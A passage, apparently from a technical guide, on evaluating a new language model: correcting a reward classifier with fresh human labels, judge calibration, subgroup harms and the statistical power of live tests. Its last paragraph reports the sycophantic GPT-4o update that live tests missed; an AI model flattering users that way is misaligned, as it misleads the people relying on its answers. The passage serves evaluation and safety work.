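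Fresh human labels on the new model's own text can expose errors that the classifier and the grader share. People label a random sample of m responses out of the N that the classifier has scored, which gives the estimate

V_fresh = (1/N) Σ r̂ᵢ + (1/m) Σ (rⱼ − r̂ⱼ).

This is the doubly robust formula without importance weights, which are not needed because the labels are for the new model's responses. The second term measures the classifier's average error. With GPT-5 in place of human labellers, the same test showed that a judge calibrated on the base model's responses overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. In the running example, the classifier's value for a policy that writes c 10% of the time is 0.085 too high. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors with 100 labels and about three with 400.

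Labellers can also compare the old and new models' responses directly. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) aims to use as few human labels as possible to estimate how often people prefer one model to another.

An average can hide harm to a small group. If the model gives harmful advice to 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, a sample of 400 conversations includes about eight with those users, too few to shift the average noticeably. Labellers should therefore report serious failures separately. They may still miss false claims that they can't verify and effects that appear only after weeks of use.

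A small live test shows how users react in their own conversations, and random assignment removes the bias from users choosing their model. But measuring rare reactions takes a lot of traffic. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, a test with 10,000 prompts per model would yield about ten hearts per model. The standard error of the difference would be 45% of the baseline rate, so even the 28% gain would be too small to detect. Han and colleagues used a million prompts per model, and their interval for the smaller gain still almost reached zero. That interval is probably too narrow, because they assigned models by user but treated every prompt as independent.

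A live test also can't detect problems that its measures don't cover, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when live tests look good. It said that fully restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. A team should therefore start with few enough users that a day of bad responses would do little damage, and add more only while the other checks remain satisfactory.
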